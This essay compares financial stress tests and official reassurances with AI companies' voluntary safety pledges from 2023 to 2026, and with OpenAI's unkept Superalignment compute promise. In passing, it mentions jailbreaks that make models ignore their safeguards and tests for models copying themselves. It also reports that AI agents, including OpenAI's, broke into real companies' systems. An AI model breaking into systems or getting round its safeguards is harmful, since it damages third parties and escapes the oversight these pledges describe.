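The figures below come from the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) and CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010).

| | United States, May 2009 | Europe, July 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 |
| Share of banking assets | Two-thirds | 65 percent |
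| Two-year losses in the harshest scenario | About $600 billion | €566 billion |
| Banks short of capital | 10 | 7 |
| Total shortfall | $185 billion, or $75 billion after steps the banks had already taken | €3.5 billion |

The two sets of banks faced losses of similar size, but the American shortfall was many times larger. Much of the difference came from the pass mark. Both tests required Tier 1 capital, a broad measure that includes some securities resembling shares, to stay above 6 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The Americans also required 4 percent in common equity, the ordinary shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. The Federal Reserve found nearly all of the shortfall in common equity and virtually none in Tier 1 capital as a whole, so the American test would have shown almost no shortfall if it had used only the European pass mark.

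The European scenario was also mild. It assumed that the EU economy would stand still in 2010 and shrink by 0.4 percent in 2011, although it had shrunk by 4.2 percent in 2009. Investors worried most that a government such as Greece's might default, but the test marked down government bonds only if banks held them for trading. *The EU stress test and sovereign debt exposures*, an OECD working paper, calculated that banks held most of their government debt outside their trading books.

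Allied Irish Banks passed the European test with €352 million to spare. The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut* explained that the pass assumed the bank would raise €7.4 billion, which the Irish regulator had demanded after a tougher test of its own. Four months later Ireland needed an €85 billion rescue, largely because of its banks, and DW (2010) reported that some dismissed the European test as a "placebo". The test can be partly defended, because CEBS had said openly that it did not cover liquidity (a bank's ability to keep finding cash), and Irish banks were losing deposits that autumn. But they were also short of capital, and in March 2011 Ireland's central bank ran another test and told four banks to raise a further €24 billion, more than half of it at Allied Irish.

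Investors learn little from a pass when a stress test rarely fails any banks. Suppose 40 banks in 100 are short of capital. A strict test fails 32 of them and wrongly fails 6 sound banks, so 54 of the 62 banks that pass are sound, or 87 percent. A lenient test fails 6 weak banks and no sound ones, so 60 of the 94 banks that pass are sound, or 64 percent. That is barely better than the 60 percent investors would have assumed without a test. A high failure rate doesn't by itself make a pass informative, though, because investors would learn nothing from a test that failed half the banks at random.

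The American test also strengthened the banks it assessed. Banks that were short of capital had a month to write a plan for raising it and six months to carry the plan out, and the Treasury was ready to provide capital that private investors would not. By November 2009 the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Dallas Fed (2009). Only one of them, the car-loan company GMAC, needed the Treasury's money to cover its shortfall. An investor who doubted the supervisors' estimates in May could still see that the banks were safer by the end of the year.

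### How investors reacted

Economists have examined both tests with event studies, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return expected given the wider market's movement. The difference, called the abnormal return, suggests whether investors learned something new.

In *The information value of the stress test and bank opacity*, Morgan, Peristiani and Savino examined four announcements about the American test, from its launch in February 2009 to the results in May. They found that investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital, but not how large the shortfalls were. When the results came out, shares in the ten banks found to need capital rose relative to the others, apparently because investors had expected larger shortfalls.

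To check this, the economists measured what investors had expected by using the share-price reaction to an announcement in late February that the government would not nationalise banks on the basis of the test. This news should have mattered only to banks that investors thought were in trouble. Among banks with the same expected gap, those with a larger announced gap had lower returns. Morgan (2011) concluded in *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* that supervisors had produced information that the market could not find on its own.

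*Banking stress test effects on returns and risks* (Neretina, Sahin and de Haan, 2014), however, found that the 2009 results did not move bank shares, although the cost of insuring against a bank's default did fall. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner point out that standard event studies can miss effects because good news for one bank and bad news for another can cancel out in an average. They used other methods and concluded that the Federal Reserve's tests do produce information.

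Investors welcomed the European results too. European bank shares rose by 2 percent on the first trading day after their release, according to *EU bank stress tests* (2010), a note from the Bank for International Settlements. *Short term stock market effects of the disclosure of the second European* (2012) puts the average abnormal return at 4.68 percent that day and 5.31 percent over the week. Shares in Allied Irish also rose. An event study can show that investors changed their minds, but not whether the change was justified.

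The data published with the European results may have been more useful than the verdicts. The BIS noted that investors particularly valued consistent figures on each bank's holdings of government bonds, which let them work out for themselves what a default would do. European supervisors published far more in 2011, about 3,400 figures for each of 90 banks. Petrella and Resti (2013), in *Supervisors as information producers*, found that investors could not predict the results of that test and treated them as relevant news. But disclosure did not make the pass mark stricter. Ellahie (2012), in *Capital Market Consequences of EU Bank Stress Tests*, observed that the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in 2011 and then needed a bailout.

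Later stress tests support the view that a pass is informative because some banks fail. *Regulatory Stress Testing and Bank Performance* (Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues, 2020) found that shares rose in banks that passed and dropped sharply in banks that failed, across twelve American and European tests between 2010 and 2018.

### How reassurance can stop a panic

European supervisors had a reason to be lenient. A commentary in SHINE, a Shanghai news outlet, argued that without a promise of public money they could not reveal that a bank was insolvent, because depositors and lenders would rush to withdraw their money. The best defence of official reassurance also rests on the fear of such a run.

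The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of a bank run in 1983. In a simple example of its logic, a hundred depositors each have $1 in a bank, which has lent out the whole $100. If the bank waits for its borrowers to repay, it will have $120 to share among the depositors. If it has to sell loans early to pay people who withdraw, it gets only 70 cents for each dollar it lent.

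Suppose 28 people withdraw. The bank sells $40 of loans to pay them, and the remaining $60 of loans eventually bring in $72, which is exactly $1 for each of the 72 people who waited. If only 10 withdraw, those who wait get about $1.14 each, so waiting is better. If 50 withdraw, those who wait get about 69 cents each and would have done better to withdraw. Each depositor's best choice depends on what the others will do, so a bank can prosper or collapse with the same loans.

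An official who announces that a bank is sound can prevent its collapse, even if officials would say this about any bank. The announcement reveals nothing about the bank's loans, but depositors who expect it to calm everybody else have a reason to stay calm themselves. *Stress tests when is full disclosure too much information*, from Smith School of Business, describes a model in which too much disclosure during a shock can have the opposite effect and set off a run on a bank that is solvent but temporarily short of cash.

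Verbal reassurance alone is a fragile defence against bank runs, because one rumour can change what depositors expect each other to do. Deposit insurance works better because insured depositors don't have to guess what others will do. If people believe the guarantee, the government seldom has to pay out.

### The European Central Bank's promise of 2012

In the summer of 2012, something like a bank run threatened Spain and Italy. Investors feared that the two countries might have to leave the euro, so they demanded higher interest to lend to them. That made the countries' debts harder to pay, which made the fear more reasonable. In late July the Spanish government had to offer more than 7.5 percent a year to borrow for ten years.

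On 26 July Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in London that the bank was ready, within its mandate, to do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro". This was a commitment, and he followed it with an assurance: "And believe me, it will be enough." Spanish borrowing costs fell at once but jumped back above 7 percent a week later, when Draghi held a press conference without a finished plan to present.

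Under the plan, announced on 6 September, the ECB would buy a troubled country's shorter-term bonds, with no limit set in advance, provided that the country accepted the conditions of a European rescue programme. By the end of the year Spain could borrow for ten years at a little over 5 percent. No country ever applied for the bond purchases, and the ECB never made any.

ECB economists Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza later estimated that the announcements had cut Italian and Spanish two-year borrowing costs by about two percentage points, while leaving German and French ones unchanged. Some of the fall may have had another cause, because European leaders had also agreed that June to begin building a banking union. But a general improvement in investors' mood should have affected German and French borrowing costs too.

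The promise was believable for reasons investors could verify. A central bank can create its own currency, so a speculator betting against Spanish bonds could not expect to outlast it. The ECB also had an obvious interest in keeping its word, since it might not have survived the end of the euro. But there were grounds for doubt, because the head of Germany's central bank opposed the programme and opponents challenged it in court until 2016. The ECB never had to buy bonds under the programme, so nobody knows whether it would have kept buying if a country had taken its help and then broken the conditions.

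### When the defence does not apply

The case for calming words depends on panic being the main cause of the damage. Suppose the loans in the bank example will repay only $60 however long the bank waits. Then a depositor who waits will lose money even if everybody else waits too. Reassurance can't save this bank, and it shifts the loss onto the people who believed it. Officials who use this defence therefore need to know that the bank is sound, or have the money to make it sound, as the American Treasury did in 2009.

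For beef, the defence applied only to farmers' losses, which did depend on what the public believed, because a panic could have ruined healthy farms. The risk of infection was the same whatever people believed. Calming the public protected sales, while consumers who might have chosen to eat something else went on eating beef without knowing that its safety was in question.

Reassurance of this kind also becomes harder to repeat once people have seen it fail. Analysts were already calling the assumptions of the 2011 European test mild when it took place. *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?* (2015), an IMF working paper, found that it was the only EU-wide test of the period to draw a significantly negative market reaction. The debt crisis was getting worse that summer, so the earlier test's reputation cannot fully explain the reaction. But the paper's comparison of American and European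 tests suggests that how authorities govern a test can matter more to investors than the pass mark or the amount of data published.

British officials could have said more cautiously in 1990 that beef was probably safe as long as slaughterhouses removed the dangerous parts, and that scientists did not yet know whether people could catch the disease. Some shoppers would have stopped buying beef, but the statement would have remained true in March 1996. Slaughterhouse workers and inspectors would also have learned from it how much the safety of beef depended on their work.

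## Safety pledges arranged by governments: 2023, 2024 and 2026

Governments have more often presented AI companies' safety promises to the public than vouched for AI themselves, as British ministers did for beef. They asked companies for such promises on a large scale in 2023, 2024 and 2026. None of the three pledges set a penalty for breaking it, so they differ mainly in what each company had to show and by when.

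| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Central promise | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | A safety framework with limits on severe risk | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | None at signing; the White House announced dates in December |
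| What the public would see | Reports on important new models | The framework | Nothing specified at signing |

### The White House commitments of 2023

President Biden brought seven companies to the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
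- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect model weights;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- study the risks to society;
- build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July text covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders would have had no obligations under it. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, so it could also apply to the new signatories, most of which were well behind the leaders.

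A year after the commitments were made, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that most companies were technically meeting most of them, often weakly. Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher behind AI Lab Watch, pointed to the rewards for reporting flaws, which Google, Microsoft and Meta all offered but which excluded important problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). These programmes arguably still kept the promise, because it was so loosely worded. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments had explicitly mentioned. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor.

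Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked much more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for public evidence on each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, so leaks and press reports did not count.

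OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, Google at 76.7 percent and Microsoft at 73.3 percent. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score is given as 54 percent in the published paper's abstract and 53.3 percent in its results.

The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Elsewhere the paper gives this average as 22.9 percent, which is impossible. The commitment had three indicators and no company met them all, so the five companies above zero earned at most two points each, or 10 of the 48 available points (20.8 percent).

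The highest average score, 92.2 percent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images. This overstates the industry's performance, because half the companies made no models that generate them and got credit for a duty that did not apply to them. The other half averaged 83.9 percent. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the American government, and no company showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand the technology.

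### Does a low score mean a broken promise?

These scores measure what companies disclose rather than what they do. A company that protects its model weights well but never says so gets zero, as does one that leaves them unprotected. Wang and colleagues accept this, and note that only the commitment on public reporting promised that anything would be published. They argue that it is still fair to judge the companies on disclosure, because the companies made high-profile public pledges and say they support transparency. They add that each security indicator was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could reveal more without helping thieves.

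That is a good argument for asking companies to disclose more, but a zero still isn't evidence of weak security, because even a careful company has a reason to keep quiet about its defences. A zero is more informative when a careful company would want to disclose what it does. For example, a reward for reporting flaws works only if outsiders know about it, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment and the average was 34.4 percent. Some zeros also mean little because the commitment to protect model weights applied even to companies that largely do not develop models.

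The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected. OpenAI got full marks for rewarding outsiders who report problems, although Stein-Perlman had found in July 2024 that the company's programme excluded issues with its models. The programme may have changed by December, or the two checks may have used different standards.

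Much of this uncertainty comes from the wording of the commitments. Two researchers wrote detailed criteria, read hundreds of documents, and separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator to judge whether each company had done what it promised. They agreed on only 75.6 percent before discussing the rest. Two people choosing yes or no at random would have agreed on about 50 percent.

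The study also cannot show that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent, but the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The public could learn little about a company from its signature, since the highest and lowest scorers had both signed.

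### Seoul and the deadline of February 2025

At a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The list was more international than the American one and included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level.

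METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the frameworks that companies had published by March 2025. Ten of the original 16 signatories were on the list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were not.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before they signed, so the promise required little more of them. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, some within days of the summit. Six companies are unlikely to have finished such documents in the same month by coincidence. The timing is better evidence that a pledge changed behaviour than anything in the record of the 2023 commitments, although it shows only that the companies wrote policies, not that they followed them.

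xAI met the date with an eight-page draft. The draft applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing, and did not explain how xAI would choose and apply measures to reduce risk, which the Seoul text required. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group that runs a public tracker of the Seoul promises, pointed out in May 2025 that this second date had passed without a new version. xAI published one in August.

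*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. They show how little a company could write and still be listed as having published a framework on time. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the criteria are stricter than the Seoul text.

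### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report, which was arguably at odds with both earlier pledges. In 2023 the company had promised to publish reports, including safety test results, for all significant new public releases. In Seoul it had promised to be open about how it applied its framework, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that the benefit didn't justify.

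Google said that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow once the model was generally available. But within days anyone could use the model for free in the Gemini app. Google published a six-page report on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. Critics called it sparse and noted that it did not mention Google's safety framework. A fuller account came out in late April.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it and to publish its safety tests on a fixed timetable. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

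Neither side could settle the argument from the text, because the pledges did not define a release or say how soon a report was due. Google's reading was possible but also convenient, since a company that may call any launch experimental can decide for itself when its duty to report begins. The delay still mattered because users relied on the model for three weeks before they could read how Google had tested it.

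### Testing by the British institute before release

The question of when the institute should see a model had come up before the dispute over Gemini. At Britain's first AI summit, in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and companies would work together to test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the institute any pre-release access. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, objected that companies could not go through separate tests in every country.

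It is hard to say who broke a promise. The published summary of the summit session described plans to cooperate on testing but did not oblige companies to hand over each new model. Sunak had presented the plans to the public as firmer than that. The Seoul text did not add such an obligation. It only called for companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing risk.

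Access had improved by late 2024, when the British institute and its American counterpart published joint reports on tests they had run before the release of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Outsiders no longer had to take a company's word that the testing had happened, but they still couldn't tell from the reports what the institutes would do about a model whose developer never offered it for testing.

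### The White House Accord of 2026

President Trump signed the newest pledge on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined both earlier rounds, were not among the signatories. The text fills one page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits", under which each company will:

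1. monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing;
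4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains, and it puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. According to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had already promised to. Some of a signatory's internal teams and controls may therefore not be a result of the Accord.

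The outside audit is the most substantial term. Its value depends on three things that the Accord leaves to the companies.

The first is the standard, because the auditor assesses whether controls operate "as intended" and the company decides what it intends. A company with modest controls could pass by running them properly. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which would help. However, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

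The second is the auditor's independence. The Accord does not say who may serve as auditor, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too much. Executives at two auditing firms raised the problem within weeks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argued for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms could gain business from stricter rules.

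Independent evidence supports the worry that auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit will report too favorably. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Judging the controls on an AI model is much harder than reading a pollution meter, so an AI auditor who wanted to please a client could probably do so more easily.

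The third is publication. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. Yet the signatories state that the controls and audits will give customers and the public confidence that the technology is operating as intended. An audit they can't read gives them little reason for that confidence, since a company could announce that it had been audited whatever the result.

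The Accord also had no deadlines for two months, until the White House set some at a meeting with the companies on 3 December. Besides hiring an auditor and forming the internal team, the companies agreed to announce by 31 December how they will introduce controls to stop models from getting into systems unexpectedly. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for those controls, as CNA reported. The auditor may therefore start work before a company has adopted the standards it will be audited against.

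None of these dates had arrived by early December, but the government had at least named people who could follow up on them. In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under four senior officials, including the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and asked it to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The report would be due around the same time as the companies' standards.

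### Do pledges weaken the demand for law?

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told reporters after the signing that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". A weak pledge could do harm if it persuaded people that they no longer needed a law.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) tested this idea in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments about voluntary environmental programmes. The participants were voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. Relatively modest programmes made all three less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

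Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI pledges. If people respond the same way, the pledge most likely to weaken support for a law is one that all the leading developers sign, even if it requires little of them. But people may judge a danger differently when they have just read about it in the news, and the Accord followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems.

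The effect may also depend on how well people understand what a voluntary measure can do. In six experiments, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, found that people supported the tax less when they could also choose a gentler measure that enrolled households in green energy unless they opted out. Support recovered when the researchers told people how little the gentler measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. By contrast, governments that announce a pledge as a landmark encourage people to overestimate what it will achieve.

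The public can be better off when a pledge replaces a law, as *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues. Suppose a strict law would be worth 100 to the public, but a campaign to pass it would cost 40. The public would gain 60 by campaigning. If companies offer a pledge worth 65, the law would add only 35, which is less than the campaign would cost. The public accepts the pledge and is better off by 5 than if it had campaigned, while the companies avoid the stricter law.

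Now suppose the companies keep only half of the pledge. The public gets 32.5 instead of the 60 it could have had by campaigning, which it would have done if it had known. In this example the pledge does harm only because people overestimate how much of it the companies will keep. It is therefore important for outsiders to find out quickly whether companies are keeping their pledges.

The American record is not evidence that pledges stop legislation. In 2023 the White House announced the commitments together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation, and the companies promised to follow them only until regulation on the same subjects took effect. The White House issued the order that October, but Congress passed no general law on AI safety. A later administration cancelled the order and left the voluntary commitments in place. In 2026 the Accord's signatories accepted that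 it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". By then Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same principles, and several states had passed their own laws.

This doesn't show how much governments would have legislated without the pledges. New dangers may have led them to seek pledges and laws at the same time, which would hide any tendency of pledges to displace laws. The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, though they come from another industry and measure what people say they want.

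### What let outsiders see who had followed through

Outsiders could check the Seoul deadline more easily than the 2023 commitments, mostly because it gave a fixed date for a document that anyone can read. They could take a list of companies and search for one document from each. Researchers assessing the 2023 commitments had to make 480 separate judgements and still could not say whether a company with no score for security had poor security.

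The dispute over Gemini shows that pledges also need to define the event that triggers a duty. If the 2023 text had required a report on the day the public could first use a model, Google would clearly have been late. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would prove completion, fit the duties to each company's role, and require companies to report publicly what they did for each commitment, for instance after six months. They particularly want companies to say what they changed because of the pledge, which would help separate new work from work they were already doing.

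A drawback of visible promises is that a company can concentrate on the part people will check. xAI had a document to show on the day of the Paris summit, and a signatory of the Accord could hire an auditor by 31 December and give it little to look at. The companies could make that harder by publishing the contract's scope, who selected the auditor, what access it had and what it found. If a company announced only that an auditor had started work, it would meet the deadline, but the public would not learn whether the controls are any good.

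## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute, and what safety promises do to staff

About two weeks before OpenAI signed the White House commitments of July 2023, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to research on how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (research on making AI systems behave as people intend).

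Compute is processing power, which at this scale comes from specialised chips called GPUs. OpenAI could have used the same chips to train new models or serve paying customers, so the promise looked like a sacrifice. Leike wrote at the time that 20 percent was "not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023). In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), the blogger thezvi doubted the research plan but welcomed the promise as "a real and meaningful commitment".

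### How much was 20 percent?

OpenAI worded the promise in two ways in its announcement. At the start, it introduced the Superalignment team and then promised the compute to "this effort". In a later paragraph, it promised the compute "over the next four years" to solving the problem, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Under the second wording, work outside the Superalignment team could count toward the promise.

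The words "secured to date" limited the promise to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, regardless of how much it bought later. This limit was easy to miss, and the South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating a fifth of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a fifth of everything the company would have until 2027.

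The team that was supposed to receive the compute never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or very little until the fourth year, according to a source quoted in Kahn's (2024) report for Fortune, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*.

These readings differ greatly when a company is growing fast. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 would supply 25 units a year, and the company's actual use tripled each year, from 25 units to 75, 225 and 675, for a total of 1,000 units over the four years.

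| Reading of the promise | Units over four years | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything OpenAI uses | 200 | 20 percent |
| A fifth of the July 2023 supply, every year | 20 | 2 percent |
| A twentieth of the July 2023 supply, every year | 5 | 0.5 percent |

The most generous reading is worth forty times the least generous one, and OpenAI could describe any of them as 20 percent.

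### Refused requests and the end of the team

Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's leaders divided up the company's compute every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between allocations. According to the sources, senior staff routinely refused the team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

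The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. One source said that the shortage had existed from the start. If so, it is doubtful that OpenAI ever planned for the promise. If the five are right, the company may have meant it and then let it lapse when Sutskever lost power.

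Later evidence favours the second account. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a 2026 magazine investigation in which four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

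A share of 1 or 2 percent would not by itself prove a breach, since in the example above a company could keep the middle version of the promise with 2 percent of its compute over four years. But that version would have required 20 percent in the first year. OpenAI could justify a smaller share that year only by pointing to a later, larger allocation, and it would presumably have told the team if it had planned one.

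Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and said that the company would concentrate more on testing the models it was developing. They did not say what had happened to the 20 percent, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. In 2026 thezvi, who had welcomed the promise three years earlier, wrote about it under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake".

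### Why nobody outside could check

An outsider checking the promise would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much of it went to superalignment each quarter, which projects counted, and when the full amount was due. None of this was in the announcement. Without a method of counting, the promise of 20 percent was hardly easier to test than a pledge to "invest heavily", though it sounded more exact.

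The public therefore didn't learn of the shortfall for ten months, and in that time OpenAI kept any goodwill the promise had earned. The shortfall became public only because staff resigned and talked to a reporter.

### What companies now disclose about safety compute

Anthropic has since reported how much of its compute it used for safety work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that companies report how they divide their compute and gave a first snapshot of Anthropic's own. In one week, which Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) dates to 13–20 July, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. In research carried out by AI agents, the share was about 12 percent.

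Safety work here included alignment, evaluations and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. That rule makes 6 percent a cautious figure. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of effort, because some safety research depends more on people than chips, and that companies have no standard way to count it.

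Anthropic's figure and OpenAI's promise are shares of different things, so they don't show that Anthropic does less than a third of what OpenAI promised. OpenAI promised part of a stock of compute, while Anthropic reported part of one week's research use, which leaves out the chips that serve customers. If a company used half its compute for customers, 6 percent of the other half would be only 3 percent of the total. Press coverage was unclear about what the percentage was a share of, as it had been in 2023. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources" went to safety monitoring.

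Even an accurate percentage can mislead, because it also depends on how much compute the rest of the company uses. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for research, 6 of them on safety, and then pauses training runs that were using 40. Safety's share rises from 6 to 10 percent, although nobody has done any more safety work. Publishing the number of units as well as the percentage would prevent this misunderstanding, but it would also reveal to rivals how much compute the company had.

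Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures like these from inside the company. It has already allowed a similar check on how much AI speeds up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know more about how much they are taking on trust than OpenAI's audience did in 2023, but they still cannot reproduce the reasoning.

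Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter system in which companies log the GPU-hours, user and purpose of every workload, publish the totals by category and submit to audits. They concede that a company with a strong motive could too easily cheat the basic version, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. In their illustration, a slowdown cuts capability research from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, and an audit that accurate would catch a company that only pretended to make the cut. But if the error is 6 percentage points of total compute, the same audit could not establish whether a company that claimed to use 6 percent for safety was using any.

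OpenAI has described a shift toward safety without saying what share of its compute safety work receives. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that safety and alignment workloads would be the first to move into its new, more secure research environments. It also estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored (inference means running a model, during or after training). This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent promised in 2023, and it doesn't show how much model activity OpenAI monitors or how much compute goes to alignment research. In a September post, OpenAI said it had moved safety work "deeper into the model lifecycle", but outsiders can't convert that description into a quantity.

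### Promises as a way to hire and keep people

OpenAI also used the 2023 announcement to recruit. It said it was looking for excellent researchers and engineers, and it urged machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch fields. Leike later called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". In late 2022 Altman had told a doctoral student who studied deceptive AI that he was thinking of committing a billion dollars to alignment, perhaps as a research prize. The student took leave from his university to join OpenAI. In the spring of 2023 Altman stopped talking about the prize and proposed the Superalignment team instead.

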